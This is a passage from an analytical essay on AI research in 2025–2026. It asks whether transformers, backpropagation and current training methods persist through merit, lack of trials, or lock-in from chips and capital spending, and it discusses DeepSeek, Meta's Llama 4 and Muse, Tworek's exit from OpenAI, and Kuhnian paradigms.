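Every model in Raschka's gallery has at least some attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) looked at seven hybrids from 2026 and found that the median share of layers with attention over the whole context was a quarter. Hybrids keep some attention for retrieval from long documents. Networks without attention can predict ordinary text about as well as small transformers. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), which came out of a course at ETH Zurich, trained both kinds with Muon and gives a perplexity of 15.24 for a model with standard attention and 15.03 for one with Gated DeltaNet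 (lower is better). But perplexity is a poor measure of retrieval from long documents.

The start-up Pathway wants to replace both the standard transformer and written reasoning. In *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), it introduced a brain-inspired network that roughly matched GPT-2-style transformers of the same size, from 10 million to a billion weights. Its newer system, which Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe, has 150 million weights and solves ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. BDH-CQ stores the demonstrations in a memory S, then repeatedly updates an internal state H,

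H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S),

and turns only the last state into an answer. With two attempts per puzzle, it solved 29.5 percent of the 400 public puzzles, at a computing cost of $0.0007 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2 percent and cost 57 times as much, or 11 times as much after a price cut.

Pathway trained BDH-CQ only on ARC-style puzzles, whereas Luna is a general language model, and the comparison sets Pathway's hardware cost against OpenAI's retail price. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported scientists' view that BDH-CQ signals a "post-transformer" era, which is a much broader claim than this evidence supports.

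BDH-CQ also had trouble extending some rules. After demonstrations with two to four bars, it sorted five bars almost perfectly, but with eight it got only 1 of 24 outputs right. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Zuzanna Stamirowska, Pathway's chief executive, says that transformers are poorly suited to handling time and learning from experience. That may be true, but Engdahl and colleagues leave language and mathematics to future work. Pathway also keeps the exact update rules and the full training recipe secret, so nobody else can test the design at a larger scale.

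Neural operators and brain-inspired chips are less direct rivals. A neural operator learns to turn one function into another, such as the current state of the atmosphere into its state a few hours later. Engineers use these networks mainly for physical simulations and train them with gradients. Brain-inspired chips, many of them designed for spiking networks, keep memory close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. In 2025 researchers ran a language model with 370 million weights on Intel's Loihi 2 chip, but it had been trained on conventional hardware.

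### Better, untried or favoured?

Next-token prediction and backpropagation may have lasted because they are better than the alternatives, because nobody has tried the alternatives at a large enough scale, or because existing chips, software and skills favour the established methods.

The first explanation is strong for backpropagation in pre-training. The advantage of gradients over random search grows with the size of the network. This advantage follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on a particular chip.

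Full attention in every layer persisted in large part because developers had seldom tried the alternatives at scale. In August 2025, Raschka wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had shown that state-space or diffusion models worked as well as transformers at the scale of the leading models. The best hybrid on one popular leaderboard ranked 22nd. Less than a year later, K3, which has a fixed memory in three-quarters of its layers, came fourth out of 580 models on Artificial Analysis's index. These are different rankings, but hybrids clearly became competitive once developers trained large ones.

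In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues that the transformer won the "hardware lottery" because it suits GPUs, and that researchers mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. The brain uses different structures for different tasks, while even the experts in a mixture-of-experts model share the same structure. But the brain's solution need not be the best one for computers. K3 also replaces most of its attention, which suggests that GPUs favour designs built from large matrix multiplications in general, not just the transformer.

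Better experiments could separate these explanations. If the established method is better, a rival with the same data, computation and tuning should still lose, and the gap shouldn't shrink with scale. Diffusion fits this pattern so far on training computation, but its disadvantage fell from 17.8 to 3.0 times after researchers improved its design and measured it properly, so early comparisons can make a rival look much worse than it is. If lack of trials is the problem, the rival should catch up as people train larger versions. If the surroundings are responsible, the rival should win when researchers count operations or energy but lose when they count dollars or days on existing chips, and moving it to suitable hardware should reverse that loss.

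A useful test of local learning rules would be to train two language models with a billion weights each from scratch, one with a local rule and one with backpropagation, and tune both with equal effort. Until someone does this, the poor results on small networks are a reason to doubt local rules, but the absence of large models trained with them is very weak evidence against them.

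## Do chips and capital hold the methods in place?

Today's methods may have lasted partly because they suit existing chips. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Four technology companies alone plan to spend over $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and this spending could also tie developers to their present methods.

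### Hooker's cases and a reply

In 1837 Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a machine that could in principle carry out any calculation. He never built it, partly because making parts with the necessary precision was too difficult. Engineers rediscovered its main principles about a century later, when they had the electronics to use them.

Neural networks are Hooker's best example. Researchers had versions of backpropagation by the 1960s and used the method to train image-recognition networks in 1989, but most of the field didn't take deep networks seriously until decades later. CPUs, the ordinary processors of the time, ran instructions largely one after another and fetched numbers from memory through a narrow channel, so they were slow at large matrix multiplications. GPUs, originally developed for graphics, do many simple operations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used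 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software can have a similar effect. LISP and Prolog, the main programming languages of AI until the mid-1990s, suited programs made of logical rules and were awkward for neural networks.

Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to correct weaknesses of standard image-recognition networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. This shows that accelerators can make an unusual idea slow to test, but not that capsule networks would have succeeded on other chips. Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to judge.

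Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, accept the hardware lottery but argue that researchers can also direct hardware design, because writing algorithms for a kind of chip that is still rare helps create a market for it. Google went further and designed its own chip, the TPU, together with its neural-network software. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, reports that the TPU did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks as other hardware.

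But Google built the TPU after neural networks had already succeeded on GPUs. Hooker points out that a new chip makes economic sense only if its use lasts more than three years, so designers build for operations with proven commercial value. Companies do design chips for new ideas, but mostly for ideas that already have customers. An untested idea has to run on hardware designed for something else, as neural networks once did.

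### What a matrix multiplier can run

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations and involves only 50 million numbers, counting the result, or about 2,700 operations per number. Multiplying one such matrix by a vector takes only about two operations per number. An accelerator is very efficient at the first task but spends most of the second waiting for data from memory.

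Methods with many small or irregular steps therefore run badly. But many methods, including most of those adopted since 2024, consist mainly of large matrix multiplications. Developers could adopt experts, compressed keys and values, fixed-size memories and the Muon optimiser on chips designed years earlier. Evolution strategies also run well on accelerators, since they need only forward passes, so the chips can't be the main reason developers prefer gradients.

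Developers have even adopted methods that strain their chips. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that MoE, long reasoning and long contexts all put more pressure on memory, which was already the weak point. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

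The extra computation that text diffusion needs in training explains its slow progress better than chip design does. Yazdanbakhsh, of Google DeepMind, worries that diffusion may lose out because chips favour transformers. But diffusion is the only trend on Ma and Patterson's list that mainly needs more arithmetic, which chip makers can supply relatively easily, so chips should favour it on their account.

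### Years for a chip, months for a method

Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop and costs $30 million to $80 million. Yazdanbakhsh also estimates two to three years, plus time for the software to mature, and says that algorithms often change within weeks or months. A team that began designing a chip when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 would have finished between September 2026 and September 2027. In the meantime, six other developers released reasoning models and MiniMax changed its attention method twice.

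This makes specialised chips risky. Cerebras and Groq filled their chips with SRAM, a very fast on-chip memory, to avoid relying on slower external memory. The idea was plausible when the companies started about a decade ago, but language models soon became too large to fit, and both companies had to add external memory. In 2024, the start-up Etched announced a chip that would run only transformers. Two years later, Kimi K3 replaced ordinary attention in most of its layers, a change that a chip with attention built into its circuits might not support.

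Nvidia took a smaller risk in September 2025 when it announced Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long prompts. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so this stage involves large matrix multiplications whatever kind of attention the model uses.

### DeepSeek's designs and the chips it could buy

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek designed the model around its hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made to comply with US export rules. Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between GPUs in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Data still moved about four times as fast within a server as over each network connection between servers. V3's router chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token, and in the paper's example the 256 experts are spread across eight servers. A token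 whose 8 experts were all on different servers would have to cross the slower network eight times.

DeepSeek therefore allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and the faster internal links pass it on to any other experts it uses there. The limit ruled out some combinations of experts, so it became part of V3's architecture, where it lasted about 16 months. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the new model removes the limit, after DeepSeek redesigned how work is divided among chips. Better hardware may also have helped.

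Faster links could make MoE models much quicker to run. Zhao and colleagues calculated that if communication were the only limit, V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second over ordinary network cards. On Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. They call this figure purely theoretical. It is also based only on the volume of data, while Ma and Patterson argue that for the small messages sent when generating text, the delay before a message arrives matters more. The racks didn't cause the switch to MoE, since Google was building MoE models years before they existed, but a company that has bought them has more reason to stay with MoE.

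Number formats show how chips and methods affect each other. Nvidia's chips had supported training with 8-bit numbers for some time before DeepSeek's V3 became the first large open model trained that way. DeepSeek found that the chips added up results with too little precision and were slow at applying a separate scale factor to each small group of numbers. It asked chip makers to fix both problems. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, already handled such scale factors in hardware.

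DeepSeek also invented a logarithmic 8-bit format, which gave better accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats in tests on models of about 7 billion parameters. But GPUs converted numbers to and from it so slowly that the conversion could add 50 to 100 percent overhead to communication, so DeepSeek dropped the format. This is a small but unusually clear case of the hardware lottery, because DeepSeek's tests had already shown that the format was more accurate.

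DeepSeek designed V4 for chips that did not exist yet. V4 stores most of its experts' weights in 4 bits, which already saves memory, but current chips multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones no faster than two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek expects that future chips could do these multiplications a third more efficiently. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) instead fits a 4-bit format to an existing chip, Huawei's Ascend. The format puts 64 numbers in each group because one unit of the chip can multiply 64 at once, whereas Nvidia's format uses groups of 16. The paper doesn't measure speed or power, so the practical benefit is uncertain.

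Models can also move between chip makers. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the DeepSeek V4 models on a cluster of Huawei chips. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) runs the smaller V4 on four older AMD accelerators. These accelerators have no circuits for 4-bit matrix multiplication, so the software has to unpack the weights as it runs, which takes extra computation. Anthropic rents Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. A developer can therefore switch chip makers without giving up its methods. But all these chips specialise in matrix multiplication, so such moves are little evidence about methods that need other operations.

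### What the spending of 2026 commits companies to

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the capital spending plans of the four largest spenders.

| Company | 2026 plan in January ($ billion) | 2026 plan in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 |

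The total is nearly three times its level two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Companies are borrowing to cover part of the cost. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's November warning that the scale and breadth of AI financing make the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. The Bank estimates these companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion,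 including debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

Little of this money ties its owners to a particular method. xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site to its rival Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, image and video generation, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements to show on social media.

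The spending does favour methods that can use large numbers of accelerators. Suppose buying chips makes up three-quarters of the cost of computation, and electricity and upkeep make up the rest. A company that already owns chips pays only the remaining quarter to keep using them. Replacing working chips would make sense only if a method that needed different hardware could do the same work for less than a quarter of the old full cost.

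Rapid growth weakens this effect. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, the chips in use today would provide only a ninth of the total in two years. Buyers could choose a different kind of hardware for the rest, though promises to buy particular chips would reduce that freedom. Epoch AI also doubts that the leading developers can keep up their present growth for long without a dramatic change in the economy. If growth slows, the installed chips will make up a larger share of the total, and replacing them will account for more of the cost of changing hardware.

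### Collingridge's four marks

A frontier data centre has all four of Collingridge's marks of an inflexible technology. It is a large unit. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana held Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s. The capital cost is high enough that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 and part of its successor. Lead times are long, and Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Data centres also depend on special infrastructure, above all electricity, and OpenAI's had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

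But a data centre is more flexible than the nuclear power stations and housing blocks that Collingridge studied. It contains thousands of similar machines, so its owner can replace them in stages. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. The machines are also programmable, so a company that regrets its training method can load different software the next day. It still has to pay for the capacity it built, even if it regrets building so much. The four marks therefore fit the commitment to large-scale computation much better than the methods that run on it.

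### Can AI rewrite the software that favours Nvidia?

Changing chips also means changing software. Engineers have spent years writing fast routines, called kernels, for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls CUDA's maturity a "decisive advantage" and finds that immature software limits rival chips more than their raw capability does.

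PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building neural networks, is a software layer above CUDA and can run on several makers' chips. This makes changing chips easier, but PyTorch favours neural networks over other kinds of machine learning. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that investment in such toolkits, together with researchers' skills and intuitions, makes switching to another approach extremely costly.

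Developers can reduce their dependence on one chip's software. Hooker recommended specialised programming languages that let engineers describe a calculation without handling every detail of the chip. DeepSeek used one such language, TileLang, to write kernels for V4.

AI-written code could lower the cost further. Moving a kernel to a different chip suits automation because the old kernel shows what the new one should do, and software can compare the outputs and speed of the two.

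The task is still difficult, because small rounding differences can matter and a correct kernel may be far too slow. AI can't add a missing circuit either, such as the 4-bit arithmetic that the older AMD chips lack. If AI systems learn to do this work reliably, existing code will lock companies in less firmly. For CUDA, a good test would be whether an AI-written port can run a frontier model on a rival chip at close to that chip's full speed.

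## What let developers switch so quickly?

Programmable chips let developers change methods, and other conditions helped them make many of the changes in months instead of years. Developers had computing power for experiments, and they could replace one stage of training without repeating the others. They also released models often, learned from one another and were afraid of falling behind. Switching still wasn't easy, as Meta found when it changed almost everything at once.

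### Computing power for experiments

The training run that produces a released model uses only a small part of a developer's research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates this fraction for three companies. Z.ai and MiniMax had disclosed their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research computing ($ million) | Share spent on final runs | Other research spending per $1 on final runs |
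|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% | $3.40 |

To put a price on the Chinese companies' final runs, Denain and Wu started from the number of FLOPs in each:

cost = FLOPs / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

An Nvidia H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOPs costs about $2.2 million. But the estimates range from 15 to 35 percent for pre-training utilisation and from $1.50 to $3 for the hourly price, so the same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, and falls to about 12 percent without it. These numbers are rough, but even if MiniMax's true share were twice the estimate, more than half of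 its research computing would have gone to something else.

That remainder goes to trial runs, synthetic training data and models that the company never releases, so it isn't all spare capacity. Companies that follow the leaders need this work too. If they could just read about what works and train a model that way, Z.ai's share for final runs should be well above OpenAI's, but it is only slightly higher.

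Growth in computing power makes experiments easier, because a company can try a new method without taking chips from an old one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 400,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. But a company doesn't need OpenAI's budget to change its methods. MiniMax has changed its attention method twice, although OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost about 35 times as much as MiniMax's in the period above.

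### Replacing one stage at a time

A developer can add a new kind of post-training to an existing base model, even someone else's. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on text generated by R1. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 percent on AIME, compared with 79.8 for R1, though the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of transfer. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many.

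This separation shows in how often developers release models. The next table compares the time between new base models with the time a developer took to release an improved version of an existing base. Meta's dates come from Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025).

| Developer | New base model | Interval | Update of an existing base | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 to V4 | 16 months | V3 to R1 | 1 month |
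| Meta | Llama 3 to Llama 4 | 12 months | Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 | 4½ months |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 to K3 | 12 months | K3 to K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| MiniMax | Text-01 to M2 | 9 months | Text-01 to M1 | 5 months |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seldom say which of their releases have a new base, so nobody can draw up the same comparison for them.

The short cycles people associate with AI are mostly post-training cycles. A new way of rewarding a model can reach users within a few months. A new arrangement of experts usually has to wait for the next base model, and so does a new attention design unless the developer can convert a finished model, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. The wait isn't obviously getting shorter. Meta's major versions came 5, 9 and then 12 months apart. Epoch AI finds that training runs for the leading models have become about 40% longer each year since 2020. It also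 thinks that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that the trend will reach this limit around 2027.

### How knowledge moved between companies

OpenAI didn't publish its method for o1, yet six other developers had public reasoning models within half a year. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, where one runner's success shows others that the effort isn't wasted. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with little public information.

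Published papers and weights made copying even easier. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how, after R1, Chinese developers shared much more than models. Moonshot released Mooncake, the software it uses to serve its models to customers, and Baidu released tools for running models cheaply. When DeepSeek published V3.2-Exp, working software for Huawei's and Cambricon's chips came out the same day.

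A company can also train on the output of a rival's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax. Epoch AI estimates those exchanges might have supplied 100 billion tokens, 25 times what it took to transfer R1's reasoning to Qwen. It guesses that training this way lets a company reach a given level of capability with several times less computation. That would narrow but not close a tenfold gap in computing power, and the company would probably still have to build its own reinforcement learning for long tasks.

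Researchers carry knowledge that papers leave out, especially about what failed. Noam Shazeer, who co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and later co-led Google's Gemini models, moved to OpenAI in June 2026 to lead its research on architecture. Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) recounts a podcast in which Shazeer explained that experience matters so much in this work because an improvement that helps a small model may not help a large one, and two good ideas may not work together. The developer gets only one experiment at full scale, and people have to judge from it which part helped.

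It's hard to show that a particular method spread because someone changed jobs. Shazeer's move came after most of the changes of this period, so it can't explain them. Staff moves may not help followers much, because the richest companies can outbid them. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

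### What rivals did after o1 and R1

Outsiders can see what competitors released after o1 but very little of how they decided to release it. DeepSeek, which already had a suitable algorithm, was the first to follow, while Meta did not release a reasoning model until 2026.

R1 seems to have changed how companies released their models at least as much as how they trained them. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Hugging Face reports that Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify a model, became nearly the default among Chinese developers. It also describes a nearly unanimous move to mixture-of-experts. R1 may have encouraged that move, but Mixtral and DeepSeek's own earlier models had already shown that the design worked.

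The effect was larger at Meta. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) write in *Meta Superintelligence* that the company's real wake-up call was losing its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek.

### Meta's move from Llama 3 to Muse

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, less than three months after R1. The two models it released, Scout and Maverick, have 109 billion and 400 billion weights, and each uses 17 billion per token. A third, Behemoth, was to have 2 trillion weights and use 288 billion per token. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) presented Behemoth as the teacher of the two smaller models, though Behemoth was still in training. Designing and training models of this size takes more than three months, so Meta had almost certainly given up dense networks before R1 appeared.

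Besides switching to mixture-of-experts, Meta adopted a new form of attention to reach a context of 10 million tokens, trained on images and text together, and rebuilt its post-training. The launch went badly. Interconnects notes that the only long-context results Meta released were for finding a planted fact. Meta advertised a high score on LMArena, where people vote between anonymous answers, but the score came from an experimental chat version that it had not released. Executives later considered not releasing Behemoth at all.

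Patel and colleagues at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis have reconstructed what went wrong with Behemoth. They write as outsiders, but the technical parts of their account make sense.

The first problem was that Meta divided the text into fixed chunks for attention. In most layers, a token could attend only to earlier tokens in its own chunk, so the first token of a chunk had no access to the text before it. A sliding window avoids these hard boundaries because it moves with the text. A long chain of thought spans several chunks, and the few layers that could attend to the whole text were apparently not enough to keep it coherent. Patel and colleagues believe that Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed this in time.

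Routing caused trouble as well. Normally each token picks its experts. Behemoth began with expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its tokens. With T tokens in a batch, E experts and an average of K experts per token, every expert takes

N = K · T/E

tokens. If K is 1, then 16 experts faced with 131,072 tokens take exactly 8,192 each, so no expert is overloaded and none sits idle. But a model that is writing produces one token per conversation at a time. With 16 conversations, each expert has only 16 tokens to choose from and takes one. During training, moreover, an expert chooses with the whole text in view, including words that a model writing its answer has not reached yet. Developers who use this method therefore usually finish with ordinary routing. Meta did too, and Patel and colleagues believe that the result was clearly worse than a model with ordinary routing from the start.

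Meta also switched its data during the run from public collections of web pages to pages gathered by its own crawler, which it struggled to clean and deduplicate. It added some design choices to the model without testing them separately, and no one had decided which of several competing research directions to follow.

Meta had plenty of chips, and rivals had already published much of what it needed to know about mixture-of-experts, but it lacked reliable tests and someone to decide between the options. Moonshot, by contrast, tested its hybrid design on smaller models before releasing K3.

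Mark Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the organisation. According to Fortune (2026), Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, and Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's typical offer to a researcher was $200 million over four years, according to Patel and colleagues.

The new division released its first product, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year and three days after Llama 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the team spent nine months on a new pre-training system, with changes to the architecture, the optimiser and the data. The team trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to their results, and concluded that the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. Maverick is an easy model to beat, but the team ran small tests first, a step Patel and colleagues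 had found missing in 2025. The model also reasons before it answers, and its training includes a penalty for thinking too long.

Outsiders can't tell how much of Llama 4's design Meta kept in Muse Spark. Meta kept the model's weights closed and, as *Life After Llama* notes, did not disclose its size or architecture. Meta's 816-billion-parameter model of October 2026, whose design is public, keeps Llama 4's mixture-of-experts approach but uses sliding-window attention.

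The new system was sound, but it did not put Meta in the lead. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) found that Muse Spark trailed two open-weight models of about the same date, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. By July, when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, it had assigned about 3,000 engineers to make reinforcement learning tasks full time and had begun recording its employees' screens as raw material. Even on an optimistic view, Kan and colleagues did not expect Meta to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic before the end of the year.

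Meta dropped its dense design in a single release, but it needed another year and many billions of dollars to build an organisation that could use the new design well. Teams at other companies that switched quickly already had the tests and ran them routinely.

### Why Jerry Tworek left OpenAI

Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and later led the team behind its reasoning models. He left in January 2026. In an interview soon afterwards, he made the best-known argument that the leading companies have become too cautious.

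The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports his argument that these companies all refine the transformer and sell products that most users can't tell apart. Each company has to keep showing strong models to hold its users and justify its spending on chips. Its organisation chart limits who can work on what, and very highly paid researchers don't want to risk their jobs on an idea that will probably fail.

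According to The Decoder's summary, risky fundamental research was no longer possible at OpenAI. In his farewell message, Tworek wrote more mildly of research that is "hard to do at OpenAI". He may also have had a more specific reason for leaving. Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving* summarises a Wired report whose sources said he left after the company sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute over the direction of research. That dispute doesn't show that OpenAI takes no risks, because the company may have preferred a different risk.

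His complaint also fits some levels of the technology better than others. Developers were willing to change architecture. Moonshot replaced most of the attention in a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, and OpenAI hired Shazeer to lead work on architecture five months after Tworek left. But no leading developer has released a large model that learns by anything other than gradients, or one that keeps learning from experience while people use it. Tworek considers the latter, known as continual learning, essential for general intelligence.

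Jerry Tworek's new company, Core Automation, is developing both learning algorithms beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning and architectures meant to scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It hopes to train models with a hundredth of the data current models use.

### Does competition favour copying over risk?

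A calculation with made-up numbers supports Tworek's general point. Suppose testing a new idea costs $50 million and has a 10 percent chance of working, and success is worth $100 million for every month before rivals catch up. With a 12-month lead, the expected gain is $120 million, which is more than the test costs. With a three-month lead, about what OpenAI had over Google, the expected gain falls to $30 million, which is less than the test costs. A rival that waits for proof can spend the same $50 million with a far better chance of success. Companies therefore have less reason to go first when others can copy them quickly.

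Yet companies did go first. OpenAI developed o1 under strong competition, DeepSeek and Moonshot published new kinds of attention that anyone could copy, and MiniMax tried a linear-attention hybrid that failed. Epoch AI suggests that companies with few chips have more reason to try risky methods that save computation, while a failed run costs the largest companies far more. But it also notes that many of the most important ideas, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power.

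These gambles could all succeed within one or two releases. They also kept gradient training, so most of the existing software still worked. Companies seem able to take that kind of risk while competing. Research that may not yield a competitive model for years is harder to pursue, because a company can fall behind in the meantime.

This tension may have affected Google in 2026. In August, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late at the time. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, as saying that Google needed to catch up in programming, while Hassabis cared more about other research, such as models that learn how the world behaves. Shipper is an outsider, though, and Google did not link the change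 in leadership to any delay.

Investors have begun to fund some of the riskier work elsewhere. The start-up Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to build systems that learn from far less data, and The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that it may abandon gradient descent. Yann LeCun, a critic of language models who was until recently Meta's best-known researcher, raised $1.03 billion for Advanced Machine Intelligence before the company was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Core Automation raised $100 million in its first round, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*, and in August 2026 Axios (2026) found a filing in which the company sought up to $500 million more.

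These three companies have raised about $1.3 billion in total. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, by Epoch AI's count, so it spends $1.3 billion in under ten days. But that is still nine times what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. It is enough to pay for a serious test of an unusual method on models of moderate size, though not on the largest models. Local learning rules and other alternatives to backpropagation have lacked evidence from such moderate-sized tests.

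The funding shows that some investors expect today's methods to be replaceable, but it isn't yet evidence that the replacements work. Some of the money comes from companies that profit from the present methods. Nvidia has invested in Advanced Machine Intelligence and Core Automation, and GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, has invested in Flapping Airplanes. A small stake in a start-up is a cheap way for a large company to follow research that it doesn't want to do itself.

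If one of these methods succeeds, the large developers will probably try to copy it or hire the people behind it. Hiring them can be expensive. Shazeer left Google in 2021, reportedly because it would not release a chatbot he had helped build, and founded the start-up Character.AI. In 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back, and he stayed for less than two years.

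## Are these new paradigms or refinements of one?

Investors in these start-ups are betting on a new paradigm, but many people in the field think several have already come and gone. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four changes of paradigm in eight years. Its account starts in October 2018, when Google released BERT, a model that could analyse text but not write a coherent paragraph. It ends in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In between, developers fine-tuned a model for each task, then prompted large models with a few examples, then trained them on instructions and human feedback, and then built reasoning models that use tools. Strictly, these are four paradigms with three changes between them. Raschka suggests that the changes may be only refinements if judged by architecture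 alone.

Three ideas from the study of science and technology make the question more precise, and they give different answers.

### Kuhn, Lakatos and the dominant design

The word "paradigm" became popular through *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by the historian Thomas Kuhn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm gives scientists puzzles and the tools to solve them. Kuhn called this puzzle-solving normal science. If scientists fail to solve some puzzles for long enough, they lose confidence and a crisis begins, which ends in a revolution if a rival paradigm takes over. Kuhn thought that work under the old and new paradigms would be incommensurable, meaning that scientists would have no neutral standard for comparing the two.

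Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gave developers new puzzles but changed few of their tools. The field did go through something like a crisis. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls the headlines of late 2024 about the death of scaling, and the disappointment with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But OpenAI had released o1 five months before GPT-4.5, so the supposed new paradigm arrived before the worst of the crisis. The old and new models were also easy to compare, since GPT-4o and o1 could be tested on the same mathematics exam.

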